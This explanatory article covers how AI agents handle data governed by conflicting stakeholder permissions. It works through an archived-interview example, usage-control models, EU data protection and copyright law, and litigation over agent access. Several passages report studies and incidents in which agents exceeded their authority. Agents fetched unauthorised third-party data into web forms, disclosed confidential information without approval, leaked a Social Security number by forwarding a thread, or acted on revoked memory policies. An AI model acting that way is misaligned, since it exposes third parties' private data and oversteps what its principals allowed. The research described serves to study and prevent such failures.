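# How AI Agents Should Handle Data Governed by Several Stakeholders' Conflicting Permissions

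## When do permissions on the same data conflict?

Data permissions are the terms on which people may read, copy, quote, share or otherwise use a piece of information. One file, such as an interview in a university archive, can carry several sets of terms, because the person it describes, the person who made it and the organisation that stores it may each set their own, and these can conflict. AI agents, which are language-model systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, now handle such files in ordinary office work.

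Ben interviewed Ana, and a university holds the interview file. Ana allows research use at the university and its partner institutions, forbids anyone to disclose her name, and expects the university to delete the file if she later withdraws. Ben lets people quote the interview if they credit him, but forbids using the text to train AI. The university lets only its staff read the file, requires any citation to name the interviewee, and keeps its records for seven years. Chen, a researcher on the staff, asks an AI agent to summarise the interview and email the summary to Dana, who works at a partner institution.

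This arrangement is ordinary. *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), from the standards body OASIS, defines a draft language for access rules that computers can evaluate, and it gives a similar case as one reason for the language. In that case, the owner of some personal information sets part of the disclosure policy, the enterprise that holds the information sets another part, and somebody has to combine the two into one decision.

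### Who has a claim, and who gives the instructions

Ana, Ben and the university are stakeholders, meaning that each has a claim over how others use the file, whether or not the law backs that claim. Ana is the data subject, the person the data describes. Ben is the creator, and the university is the institution.

Chen is the principal, the person for whom the agent acts. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) uses "principal" more broadly, for any entity whose authority, identity, policy obligations or accountability bears on an agent's action, and puts users and data subjects together in the top layer of its scheme. The interview case needs the narrower sense to distinguish Chen, who tells the agent what to do, from Ana, whose terms the agent must respect even though she may never learn that it exists.

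A policy is one stakeholder's terms in a form that a person or program can check. It may contain permissions (acts the stakeholder allows), prohibitions (acts the stakeholder forbids) and duties (acts a person must perform as a condition of use, such as crediting Ben). OASIS and many engineers call duties "obligations".

*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang et al., 2025) describes an agent as a language model, a system prompt that defines its function, a memory and a set of tools. A tool call is a request from the agent to outside software, for example to open a file or send an email. Chen's errand takes at least two calls, one to read the interview and one to write to Dana. In a well-built system, an enforcement point allows or blocks each call based on the result from a decision point, the component that evaluates the policies.

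Access control determines whether someone may obtain an item, and usage control determines what they may do with it before, during and after access.

Chen's request passes access control because Chen is on the staff, but the email raises a problem. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) examine a similar task, in which an assistant prepares a report from approved records and delivers it to a named recipient. They count separate decisions for reading a record, passing it to an outside processing service, sharing the draft with a reviewer and delivering the report. They point out that permission for one step does not establish permission for the next, which is why every tool call should be checked. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies enforcement to the action itself, so a message can be stopped even when the agent obtained the data lawfully.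 Besides allowing or blocking an action, it adds the option of sending it to a human for review.

### Four kinds of problem

The table sets the three policies against what might happen to the interview.

| Event | Ana | Ben | University |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the file for Chen | Permits | Silent | Permits |
| The agent emails a summary to Dana | Permits | Silent | Prohibits |
| The summary quotes a passage | Permits, without her name | Permits, with credit to him | Silent |
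| The summary cites the interview | Prohibits her name | Silent | Requires her name |
| Ana withdraws in the third year | Requires deletion | Silent | Requires keeping |

Dana's row shows the simplest conflict, in which one party permits what another prohibits. Ana allows partner institutions to use the interview, but the university restricts it to staff. Although the university restricted the file, the restriction probably covers a summary too, since an archive that keeps outsiders from a transcript is unlikely to want them to have its contents in shorter form. If so, the email breaks the university's rule. A fixed rule for combining policies, such as one where any prohibition overrides a permission, will at least produce an answer here.

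Ben's policy neither permits nor prohibits a summary. He may have thought only of quotation because that was what people did with interviews when he wrote his terms, and a summary uses less of his wording than a quotation would. Or he may have meant his list to be complete. The text supports both readings. OASIS defines a separate result for this case, "NotApplicable", alongside "Permit" and "Deny", which keeps a system from treating a missing rule as a decision. Somebody still has to choose what the system does next.

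The rules about Ana's name impose incompatible duties. The university wants every citation to name the source, and Ana's prohibition amounts to a duty to hide it, so no citation can satisfy both. An agent could send the summary without a citation, which would satisfy the letter of both rules, but Dana could then no longer trace what she was reading. A similar conflict arises wherever someone wants evidence that an agent behaved well, because a full record of how it handled Ana's name would include the name. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of thirty experts who noticed that the logs that make an agent accountable can themselves expose the people they are supposed to protect.

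Permissions can also change over time. Because Ana can withdraw hers, an act that is permissible on Monday may be forbidden on Thursday. Zhou and Zhang trace how the effect of withdrawal depends on how far the work has got. Withdrawal can block future reads, but material the agent has already stored needs further controls on its use and release. A request that an outside service has already accepted stops only if that service cooperates, and information cannot be recalled from a recipient who has it. So if Ana changes her mind while the email is waiting in a queue, a system can respect her wish by checking her permission again before sending, but it cannot do so once the email has reached its recipient.

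The university's seven-year retention period is still running. AI companies face the same conflict between deletion and retention. According to *PromptPET* (2026), a paper on disguising sensitive details in the text people send to AI systems, providers may keep data in safety or human-review pipelines after a user deletes it, and legal or regulatory duties may require them to preserve some of it.

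A cautious agent can't always avoid these conflicts by refusing, but in Dana's case refusing breaks no stakeholder's rule. If the agent doesn't send the email, the university has no objection. Neither does Ana, who allowed research at partner institutions but didn't require it. Leaving a permission unused doesn't violate it. Refusing also avoids the problems of Ben's silence and the conflict over the name, because the citation rule applies only to someone who cites. The drawback is that Chen doesn't get a summary.

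The agent cannot resolve the conflict over the withdrawal by refusing requests, because the university must still either keep the file or delete it. If it deletes the file in the third year, it breaks its own retention rule, and if it keeps the file, it breaks its promise to Ana.

A condition that Zhou and Zhang propose for planning helps to show where the difference lies. They want an agent to look, among the plans good enough for its goal, for a plan π that satisfies

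A(π) ⊆ G

where A(π) is the set of permissions the plan requires and G is the set the agent currently holds. A plan that does nothing requires no permissions, so it satisfies this condition whatever G contains (it fails only as a way of getting the job done). With several stakeholders the contents of G are in dispute, but the empty plan stays safe however the dispute comes out. Duties do not appear in the condition at all. Once one stakeholder requires an act and another prohibits it, and the requirement holds whether or not anyone asks to use the data, doing nothing is a breach too and no plan complies with both.

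The withdrawal problem would be easier to resolve if Ana were entitled only to stop new research, not to have her file deleted. The university could then follow both rules by locking the file away until the seven years were up. Whether she can insist on deletion is a question for the university and perhaps for a lawyer. An agent that settles it by deleting the file, or by quietly keeping it, makes a decision that belongs to someone with authority over the rules.

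### What an agent changes

Archives faced such conflicts long before AI. An archivist who got Chen's request would probably check the consent form, notice where Dana works and ring somebody. An ordinary program, such as a script that sends a catalogue extract to a fixed address every night, can't make such judgements, but it follows steps its programmers wrote, so a reviewer can check them once in advance. An agent offers neither safeguard reliably. Zhou and Zhang point out that agents assemble their sequence of calls at run time, unlike conventional systems, which fix theirs in code. Agents do this from natural language that mixes instructions with whatever they have retrieved.

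As a result, nobody knows beforehand which permissions the task will need. To give Chen a summary, the agent might process the interview on the university's own machines or send the text to a hosted service. The hosted service would put the interview in another company's hands, and *PromptPET* lists model training among the uses that providers may make of such data. Ben's ban on AI training, which seemed irrelevant to Chen's request, would then become relevant because of a choice the agent made halfway through the job. Wu and colleagues find mobile phone permission systems a poor fit for the same reason. Users cannot approve a list of data at installation when the list does not yet exist, and a prompt for every item would interrupt the automation they wanted.

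Agents also seek out data they are not authorised to use. *GapLeak* (Cheong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested web agents on forms with a field that the user's own materials could not fill. A person would leave such a field blank, but the agents tended to fetch the answer from sources they could reach but were not authorised to use. Their submissions included details of other people, such as a job applicant's references or a traveller's companions. The tests assumed a website operator who words the form to draw out the information, and they used models, including GPT 5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, that newer ones have since overtaken. Even so, if Dana's institution collected summaries through a web form with a field for the interviewee's name, the agent could find Ana's name and might submit it.

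The file itself is unlikely to stop the agent. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026) observes that files, unlike databases, usually have no access rules of their own, so an agent can read in full any file it can open. Ana's and Ben's terms may be in a consent form in a different folder, which the agent has no reason to open.

Once the agent has read the interview, it holds the text alongside other material it has gathered, such as Chen's emails, the archive catalogue, and perhaps a calendar entry with Ana's name and the date of the recording. Combined with these, a transcript without names can become identifiable, and it is hard to decide what terms should apply to the combined data. Agents can also carry information from one setting into another. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, cite a 2025 incident in which a startup's agent disclosed confidential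 information about a possible company acquisition to an outsider without approval, then sent an apology, also without approval. Such disclosures can happen without an attacker. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes a hypothetical chief financial officer whose agent answers questions in a shared chat channel. The agent works with the officer's access, which covers salaries, so it may tell the whole channel what people earn. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *A Vision for Access Control in LLM-based Agent Systems*, conclude from such problems that agents need control over where information flows, in addition to yes-or-no decisions about access.

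Memory prolongs the problem. Lahjouji and Colaco note that what an agent writes to memory in one session can surface in another, in front of a different user. If Ana withdraws and the university deletes the file, the agent may still have notes on the interview among its records of Chen's projects. Jenkins and colleagues expect that such stored experience will be difficult in practice to separate from the state the agent needs to work.

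Delegation spreads the problem across systems. Chen's agent may hand the draft to a second agent for checking. When Ana withdraws her consent, the second agent has to be told too, and Jenkins and colleagues warn that it may keep working as if she still consented.

An archivist who rang somebody would be keeping absent people in mind, which agents also do badly. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks probing live agents that had email accounts, chat access and control of their own machines. The team concluded that the agents lacked a "stakeholder model", a coherent picture of whom they serve, whom their actions affect and what they owe to each, and that by default they satisfied whoever was speaking most urgently, most recently or most coercively. The study was exploratory and the researchers set out to make agents fail, so the results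 can't be used to estimate how often this happens. In one case close to Ana's, an agent refused a direct request for someone's Social Security number, but when the researcher asked it to forward the whole email thread, it sent the thread with the number still in it.

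## Whose permission counts?

An agent that kept Ana, Ben and the university in mind would still need to know how binding each of their terms is. Some terms are backed by statute, and a court would enforce them even against someone who never agreed to them. Others bind only people who signed an agreement or work for the university, and a few are wishes that nobody has to follow. The wording rarely shows the difference. For example, "No AI training" reads the same whether Ben has legally reserved his rights or is only giving his opinion.

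It helps to know who can waive each kind of claim and what can override it. The answers vary by country, so suppose the university is in the European Union.

### Data protection

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about any identifiable living person, so it protects Ana whether or not she signed a form. It also protects people the archive may not think of as data subjects. In *Nowak* (2017), a case about a marked exam script, the EU's Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments can be personal data of both the candidate and the examiner. By the same reasoning, the interview probably contains Ben's personal data as well as Ana's. If Ana talks about her sister, it also contains the sister's data, and the sister may not know that the interview exists.

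Consent is only one of six grounds on which the GDPR lets an organisation process personal data. The others are a contract with the person, a legal obligation, the protection of someone's life, a task in the public interest, and a legitimate interest that the person's own interests don't outweigh. So the form Ana signed may not be what makes the archive lawful. Universities often rely on the public-interest ground for research and collect consent forms because research ethics requires them. These forms look like the ones used to get consent under the GDPR.

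The difference matters when Ana withdraws. If the university relied on her consent under the GDPR, she can withdraw it at any time, as easily as she gave it. The university must then stop using the interview, although its earlier use remains lawful. If it relied on a public-interest task, Ana has no GDPR consent to withdraw. She can object, but the university may continue where the research is necessary for that task. The university must choose its ground beforehand. The European Data Protection Board, the joint body of the national regulators, advised in its 2020 guidelines on consent that an organisation may not switch from consent to another ground when problems arise with the consent.

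Withdrawal also doesn't guarantee deletion. Under Article 17, the university must erase the interview once Ana has withdrawn consent and no other legal ground remains. But it may keep the data if EU or national law requires it to, if it needs the data for a legal claim, or if erasure would make research or public-interest archiving impossible or seriously impair it. Other exceptions protect public health and freedom of expression.

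This partly settles the clash between Ana's withdrawal and the seven-year rule. The rule can override her right to erasure if it comes from a national law on research records, but not if the university wrote it for its own convenience, because then it isn't a legal obligation. Whether the research exception applies depends on how much erasure would harm the study. Removing one interview out of forty will seldom ruin a project, but a life history of Ana would be impossible without her data.

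Article 15 of the GDPR entitles Ana to a copy of her data, but the copy must not adversely affect the rights and freedoms of others. Suppose she asks for everything the university's agent holds on her, and its notes include another interviewee's remarks about her. The GDPR's recitals, which guide its interpretation, rule out refusing her whole request because of such a conflict. In a 2023 case against the Austrian data protection authority, the Court of Justice called for balancing the rights involved and, wherever possible, handing over the data in a way that doesn't infringe the rights of others. The university would probably have to give Ana the notes with some passages blacked out.

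Ana can agree to a use of her data, but she can't give up the right to withdraw that agreement. Neither Ben nor the university can agree for her.

### Copyright

Ben's claims depend on whether he owns any of the copyright. Ana spoke most of the words, and in some countries a speaker owns the copyright in what she says once somebody records it. Ben's employer may own what he produced at work. Whoever owns the copyright can license it, sell it or decline to enforce it. The author's right to be named is harder to give up, and in France an author can't give it up at all.

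Copyright protects wording, not facts or ideas, so a summary in fresh words probably doesn't need Ben's permission. This makes his silence about summaries less of a problem than it looked. A quotation does use his wording, but EU law lets member states allow quotation for purposes such as criticism or review if the person quoting follows fair practice and, where possible, names the source and author. Ben's demand for credit adds little to those conditions.

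His ban on AI training is a different sort of claim, and under EU copyright law it can bind only some users. The 2019 copyright directive has two exceptions for text and data mining, which it defines as automated analysis of digital text and data to generate information. Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions mine works for scientific research if they have lawful access to them. Ben can't opt out of this exception, and Article 7 makes any contract term that contradicts it unenforceable. Article 4 lets anyone else, including commercial AI companies, mine works unless the rightholder has expressly reserved the right to do so. The EU's AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting such reservations.

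So the same sentence in Ben's terms can legally stop a hosted AI service from training on the interview, but not Chen's colleagues from mining the archive for research. For works on the open web, Article 4 gives machine-readable means as an example of an appropriate way to reserve rights, and courts have had to decide what counts as machine-readable. When a photographer sued LAION, a non-profit that compiled a large image dataset, a Hamburg court ruled for LAION in 2024 but suggested that a ban in ordinary language might suffice, since AI can read it. The appeal court upheld the result in December 2025 but was stricter about whether such wording is machine-readable, at least for the technology of 2021. Stating the reservation in a technical format would avoid that dispute. Reserving rights is easier for an interview in a closed archive, because a contract or a plain declaration is enough.

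### Contract, house rules and preferences

A contract binds the people who made it, and together they can change it or release each other. If Dana's institution has signed a data-sharing agreement with the university, the university can enforce its terms, but if Dana only receives an email, no contract binds her. Statute overrides contract, as it does with data mining for research.

The staff-only rule is weaker still. The university made it, so anyone there with the authority to do so can grant an exception. The rule binds Chen as an employee, but it can't take away a right that the law gives someone else. If Ana asks for a copy of her own interview, the university can't refuse on the grounds that only staff may read it. The rule also can't create a permission that Ana withheld.

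People have some preferences that no rule protects. Ana might prefer that researchers from a certain political party not read her interview, without having made this a condition. A considerate archivist may honour that preference, and the university may override it for a good reason. But a preference can become a claim, for example when Ana puts it in a contract or uses her right to object under the GDPR.

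### When the user agrees and the platform refuses

American courts have been considering whether an AI agent may use a customer's account when the customer permits it but the platform does not. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet, whose optional Assistant can shop on Amazon through a customer's account. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not authorise the company's AI products in its store, and Perplexity declined to have the Assistant identify itself in a way that would have let Amazon block it. In a cease-and-desist letter, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of deliberately evading identification and putting customers' data at risk. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian law.

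Amazon relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a decision by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Power, a rival social network, had used Facebook accounts with their owners' consent. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the court held a platform may revoke a third party's access even if users have shared their passwords. Power needed permission from both the users, who controlled their data, and Facebook, which stored it.

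On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney applied that rule to Perplexity. According to Search Engine Journal, she found strong evidence that Comet had entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". She issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban while the case continued, and told Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data it had obtained, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. The ban never took effect. She had delayed it for a week, and Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit then put it on hold for the appeal.

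On 4 August the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction. The anti-hacking law punishes whoever intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and the judges concentrated on who had accessed Amazon's computers. In the law firm Wilson Sonsini's account of their reasoning, the customer's browser fetches a page from Amazon, the Assistant analyses what the browser displays, and Perplexity's servers receive that information and send back instructions. Those servers never contact Amazon's, so Perplexity had not accessed Amazon's computers itself. It had not accessed them through the Assistant either, because the law concerns access by a person and the opinion calls the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). This left the customer as the one who had accessed them. The judges added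 that Amazon's reading could expose customers themselves to criminal liability, and that courts should resolve doubts about a criminal statute against liability.

The court considered who had accessed Amazon's site, not whether Perplexity had authorisation, as ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) points out, so the ruling doesn't establish that a user's permission overrides a platform's refusal. *Power Ventures* still stands, and a company that does the accessing itself may still need permission from both the user and the platform. Rijo's *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (2026) reports that the judges also left open Perplexity's comparison of the Assistant to a Safari browser filling in an address at checkout. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* warns that the result could differ for a more autonomous agent,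 or for one whose maker's servers contact the website directly. Even for Comet, the court only assessed how likely Amazon was to win.

Many agents already run on their makers' servers. The lawyer Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, gives the example of OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, which works on its own virtual computer. Wu thinks an agent's location is a poor test and would instead ask whom the agent is acting for. An agent that follows its user's directions would presumptively inherit the user's access, but would lose it if the provider used the session for its own purposes. However, the platform sees only the agent's requests, not the user's instructions. Wu replies that the platform can examine those requests on its own servers and obtain the rest in litigation, but that is a slow way to decide whether to grant access. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting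 on McCarthy's article, sees a policy problem on each side. If websites can bar people by contract, ordinary browsing becomes legally risky, but Amazon had stated its wishes clearly and it isn't obvious why the law should ignore them.

Amazon must now rely mainly on contract law. In a footnote, the judges left Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service. An earlier case suggests how much those terms can matter. hiQ, which collected public LinkedIn profiles, had won in the Ninth Circuit under the anti-hacking law. But as Ropes & Gray recounts, it then lost on breach of contract and accepted a judgment that included $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction.

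According to FindLaw, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit on 18 August to rehear the case. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court refused on 10 September, leaving the ruling in place. On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon had just blocked Muse, a Meta assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the product, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that an unauthorised agent breached the conditions they had agreed to.

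For Chen, the case means that only a partner archive can lift its own ban on agents, because Chen's permission covers only what Chen is entitled to do. If Chen's agent logs in with Chen's password despite the ban, Chen may be in breach of the archive's terms. If the agent runs on its maker's servers, the maker may be liable too.

### When a court orders what users want deleted

A court order to preserve ChatGPT conversations brought users' deletion choices into conflict with OpenAI's legal duty to keep data. OpenAI normally deleted a chat within thirty days of the user deleting it. The New York Times and other publishers, which were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, argued that the deleted chats might contain evidence of ChatGPT reproducing their articles. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang in New York ordered OpenAI to keep and set apart all output logs that it would otherwise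 delete, including those that users had asked it to delete and those that privacy laws might require it to delete.

OpenAI objected that the order broke its promises to users, but Judge Sidney Stein upheld it on 26 June. The order did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu, or business customers whose agreements already prevented OpenAI from storing their data. Users had the most at stake in whether their data was deleted, but when a few tried to join the case to defend their privacy, Wang refused them.

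The parties later agreed to end the arrangement, and Wang approved their agreement on 9 October 2025. OpenAI's general duty to save new chats ended as of 26 September, but the company had to keep the chats it had already saved. In a separate dispute, Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and Stein affirmed the order in January 2026.

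A court order can therefore override a deletion promise that the company was willing to keep. OpenAI held the saved chats separately for the litigation, and the duty to preserve them gave it no new right to use them for anything else. If a court ever ordered the university to preserve Ana's interview, the file should stay in a locked store and no longer appear in Chen's search results. The order's legal effect is less clear for European users, because the GDPR's exception for legal obligations covers only obligations under the law of the EU and its member states. OpenAI would have to rely on the exception for legal claims instead.

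### Judging the flow of information

None of these rules helps Ana's sister much, since she signed nothing and may never learn that she has rights. In "Privacy as Contextual Integrity" (2004) and the book *Privacy in Context* (2010), Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, argues that people expect information to flow in ways that suit the setting in which they shared it, and that a flow violates privacy when it breaks that setting's norms. Her theory starts from these norms rather than from signatures.

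Helen Nissenbaum describes a flow of information by five things: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type of information it is, and the transmission principle, or the terms on which it is shared. Suppose a patient tells a doctor about an illness in confidence. The doctor may tell a specialist without asking again, because such sharing is normal in medicine, but may not tell the patient's employer. Only the recipient differs between the two cases. Consent is one transmission principle, and others include confidentiality, need and legal compulsion.

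Counting consents can permit too much or too little. A hundred interviewees may agree to let a company infer their neighbours' incomes, but the neighbours would still have grounds to complain. "Big Data's End Run around Anonymity and Consent" (Solon Barocas and Helen Nissenbaum, 2014) makes the related argument that the few people who disclose something can reveal it about the many who don't. Conversely, a historian can quote a dead politician's letters without permission from everyone the letters mention. Under Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, the proper use of an interview depends on what people expect when they talk to an academic researcher. They probably expect other scholars to read a summary, but not a stranger's chatbot to repeat what they said about a sister's illness.

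The most serious objection is that settings don't have one set of norms. The sociologist James Rule made this argument in 2019 in "Contextual Integrity and its Discontents". People disagree about what a hospital or an archive is for, and those with power over a setting often shape its customs. A theory that takes its standard from existing practice may then approve whatever the powerful have made normal. It also gives little guidance where customs haven't settled, as with agents that read archives and write emails.

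Nissenbaum replies that custom is only the starting point. A flow of information that departs from the norms is suspect, but it should then be compared with the old practice by asking whose interests each serves, how each affects freedom and fairness, and whether each furthers the purposes of the setting. This answers the charge of conservatism, because a bad custom can be rejected, but stakeholders may still disagree about what those purposes are. Ana may think an archive exists to protect the people who trusted it, while the university may think it exists to let scholars check each other's sources, and the theory has no procedure for choosing between them. It is more useful for noticing people whom no policy mentions, and for working out what is allowed when someone, like Ben, hasn't said, than for settling a dispute between stakeholders who have stated their terms. Researchers have also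 built tests of language models on the theory.

### What developers tell their models

A model that reads Ana's terms already has instructions about how to treat them. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, names three kinds of principal: Anthropic, operators (the businesses and individuals who build products on Claude) and users. Under it, Claude should treat instructions from anyone else, and instructions inside documents, emails and search results, as information and not as commands. Claude should still care about people who aren't its principals. In a negotiation, for example, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing that side's interests. Anthropic also asks it to act as a conscientious professional would, which includes handling entrusted information responsibly and not harming or deceiving third parties on a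 principal's behalf. Claude must weigh privacy and intellectual property among other values, with no fixed ranking.

OpenAI takes a similar approach in its Model Spec (December 2025). It ranks instructions by who gives them, with its own rules above the developer's and the developer's above the user's. Quoted text, attachments and tool outputs have no authority by default. OpenAI separately tells its models to protect people's privacy, to refuse requests for private or sensitive information about someone even if it is somewhere online, and to respect creators' rights. It recognises that what is private depends partly on context, which is close to Nissenbaum's view.

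If documents had authority over an agent, anyone could take it over by hiding commands in a web page. But denying documents authority also affects Ana's consent form. When Chen's agent reads "do not disclose my name" there, it should take the line into account as information about what Ana wants, but whether it obeys is a matter of its judgement. The university has a stronger position if it builds the archive's agent, because it is then the operator and can write its staff-only rule and its citation rule into the system prompt, where they rank above Chen's requests. This ranking reflects who configured the software, not who has the better legal claim. The university can correct this by adding Ana's and Ben's terms to the system prompt and noting which ones it has no power to waive.

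### Which of the interview's terms can give way

We can now sort the claims in the interview case, assuming that the university relied on Ana's consent under the GDPR and that Ben owns the copyright in the text.

| Claim | Basis | Who can waive it | What can override it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: no disclosure of her name | Data protection law, and the university's promise | Ana | A legal duty to disclose | Binds |
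| Ana: research use at the university and partners only | The scope of her consent | Ana | A separate legal ground | Binds |
| Ana: deletion on withdrawal | Data protection law | Ana, by not asking | A legal duty to keep, a legal claim, serious harm to research | Binds unless an exception applies |
| Ben: credit for quotations | Copyright | Ben, within national limits | Little, where naming him is possible | Binds |
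| Ben: no AI training | Reservation of mining rights | Ben | The exception for scientific research | Binds outside companies |
| University: staff only | House rule | The university | Ana's right to a copy | Can be traded |
| University: name the interviewee | House rule | The university | Ana's prohibition | Gives way |
| University: keep for seven years | House rule, unless a law prescribes it | The university, if it is a house rule | Ana's right to erasure | Gives way, unless a law prescribes it |

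The university can waive its citation rule, but Ana hasn't waived her prohibition. To mostly resolve the conflict over the name, the summary should instead cite an archive number that lets Dana trace the source through the university. The email to Dana needs approval from someone who can relax the staff-only rule. That person would give up nothing the law protects by agreeing, and Ana has already agreed to sharing with partner institutions. Chen can ask for the exception, but neither Chen nor the agent can grant it.

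An agent may not ignore the rule just because it "can be traded" and nobody has complained. The university might be keeping outsiders away for a reason that isn't in the policy, such as a promise to another interviewee.

Three facts missing from the policies could change the table: the legal ground the university chose when it collected the interview, who owns the copyright, and whether a statute sets the seven-year period. The university's staff would have to find these out and record them with the file, because an agent that reads only "keep for seven years" can't tell whether the period is required by law or is just office practice.

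## How can permissions govern use after access?

Recording the terms with the file helps only if a system keeps applying them after the agent opens it. Ben's terms concern quotation, which comes after reading, and Ana may withdraw at any time. Usage control covers this period after access. Much of the work on it builds on UCON-ABC, a model that Park and Sandhu set out in *The UCONABC Usage Control Model* (2004). They wanted one framework for ordinary access control and digital rights management, the technology that limits what buyers can do with e-books and music files.

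### The parts of the model

In UCON-ABC, a subject exercises a right over an object. Here the subject is Chen's agent, the object is the interview, and the rights include reading and quoting. Subjects and objects have attributes, such as a person's employer or a document's confidentiality level. Park and Sandhu treat a subject as an individual person for simplicity, so the agent has to use Chen's attributes.

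A traditional system starts from a list of who may do what. Under UCON-ABC, the system instead works out whether a right exists when somebody tries to exercise it, using three kinds of test. Authorizations test the attributes of the subject and the object. Obligations test whether someone has performed a duty the use requires. Conditions test the environment, such as the time of day or the location of the computer. The system can run each test before the use starts or while it continues.

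For an example that uses all three, suppose Ben also limits each project to three quotations and the university wants the interview to stay on its own machines. In the rules below, s is the agent and o is the interview.

The staff-only rule is an authorization that the system tests before use:

allowed(s, o, read) ⇒ employer(s) = university

The agent may read the interview only if the person it works for is on the university's staff. The arrow means that employment is necessary but not sufficient, so other requirements can also apply.

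Ben's demand for credit is an obligation:

allowed(s, o, quote) ⇒ preFulfilled(s, credit to Ben, insert)

The brackets list who must act, what the act concerns and the act itself, so the agent may quote only after it has inserted the credit. Someone other than the requester may have to act, as in one of Park and Sandhu's medical examples, where a doctor may operate only after the patient has agreed to a consent form.

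The rule about machines is a condition, which the system tests during use:

stopped(s, o, read) ⇐ ¬onConChecked(machine ∈ university machines)

The system stops the reading if the machine doing the work isn't one of the university's.

Ana's consent works best as an authorization that the system keeps testing:

stopped(s, o, r) ⇐ ¬(consent(o) = given)

Here r stands for any right, so the loss of consent ends quoting as well as reading.

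Ben's limit needs an attribute that changes with use:

allowed(s, o, quote) ⇒ quotesLeft(s) ≥ 1

preUpdate(quotesLeft(s)): quotesLeft(s) = quotesLeft(s) − 1

The first line requires at least one remaining quotation, and the second subtracts one before the agent quotes. Other attributes change later. A service that disconnects whoever has been idle longest must record activity during use, while one that charges by the minute adds up the bill afterwards. Three kinds of test, two timings and four options for updates (none, before, during or after) make 24 combinations, of which Park and Sandhu keep 16. They drop every case in which a condition changes an attribute, because users don't control conditions such as the time of day.

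### Chen's agent at work

Chen's agent asks to open the file. The university's monitor, trusted software that serves as both decision point and enforcement point, confirms that Chen is on the staff, the machine belongs to the university and Ana's consent is in place, then opens the file. The agent drafts a summary with three quotations. For each one, the monitor checks that Ben is credited and lowers the counter. When the agent tries to add a fourth, the counter is at zero and the monitor refuses. The agent can still read the interview and describe it in its own words, because the counter limits only quotation.

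If Chen starts a second agent on the same project, both must share one counter. In *Decentralized Distributed Data Usage Control*, Kelbert and Pretschner discuss limits of this kind, such as a rule that no more than three employees may ever read a document. A central monitor can enforce them if it observes every relevant system, but that takes a lot of communication.

Halfway through the work, Ana withdraws, and an archivist changes the interview's consent attribute. At its next check, the monitor detects the change and stops the session. Park and Sandhu would call this attribute "immutable" because using the data doesn't change it, though an administrator can. They require the consent condition to hold throughout the use but let the system's builder decide how often to check it. A monitor that checked once a day could let the agent work for up to a day without consent.

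A monitor can interrupt a song because it takes several minutes to play. An agent can read a whole interview in one call, and the text then stays in its context, the material the model works from. If the monitor governs only reading, it has nothing left to stop when Ana withdraws. The university would do better to define the right as using the interview for Chen's task. Each later call that quotes, saves or sends something from the interview would then need a valid permission.

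### What stopping cannot undo

Revocation under UCON-ABC blocks further reads and, with the broader right, any later use that passes through the monitor. The model has no step that removes text from the agent's context, erases notes in its memory or recalls an email from Dana's inbox. In TUM's *Overview* of its work, Pretschner's group at the Technical University of Munich points out that people who want to protect data usually want to protect every representation of it. A downloaded picture exists in forms such as network packets and a cached file, and the interview exists as a file, a context, a set of notes and a draft. Simply stopping the agent may even prevent it from deleting its own notes.

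Marking an agent's stored notes as revoked may not stop the agent from acting on them. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, gave five agent-memory systems a revoked policy and its replacement, then tested whether agents still acted on the old one in nine scenarios with nine models. None of the five systems enforced revocation by default. The revoked policy came back in searches, ranked above its replacement and led agents to the unsafe action. Shen and colleagues propose a guard between the agent and its memory that withholds revoked records.

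*ClawMMU* (2026) describes how a system can block invalid copies that are hard to find. Each page of memory has a counter that starts at zero and rises by one when the owner revokes or corrects the page. Notes made from the page store the counter's value at the time. If the agent took its notes when the interview's counter was zero and Ana's withdrawal has since raised it to one, the values don't match and the system refuses to load the notes. The current counters stay outside the agent's saved checkpoints, so restoring an old checkpoint doesn't restore the permission. However, the notes still exist, so a university that must erase Ana's data has to find and delete them.

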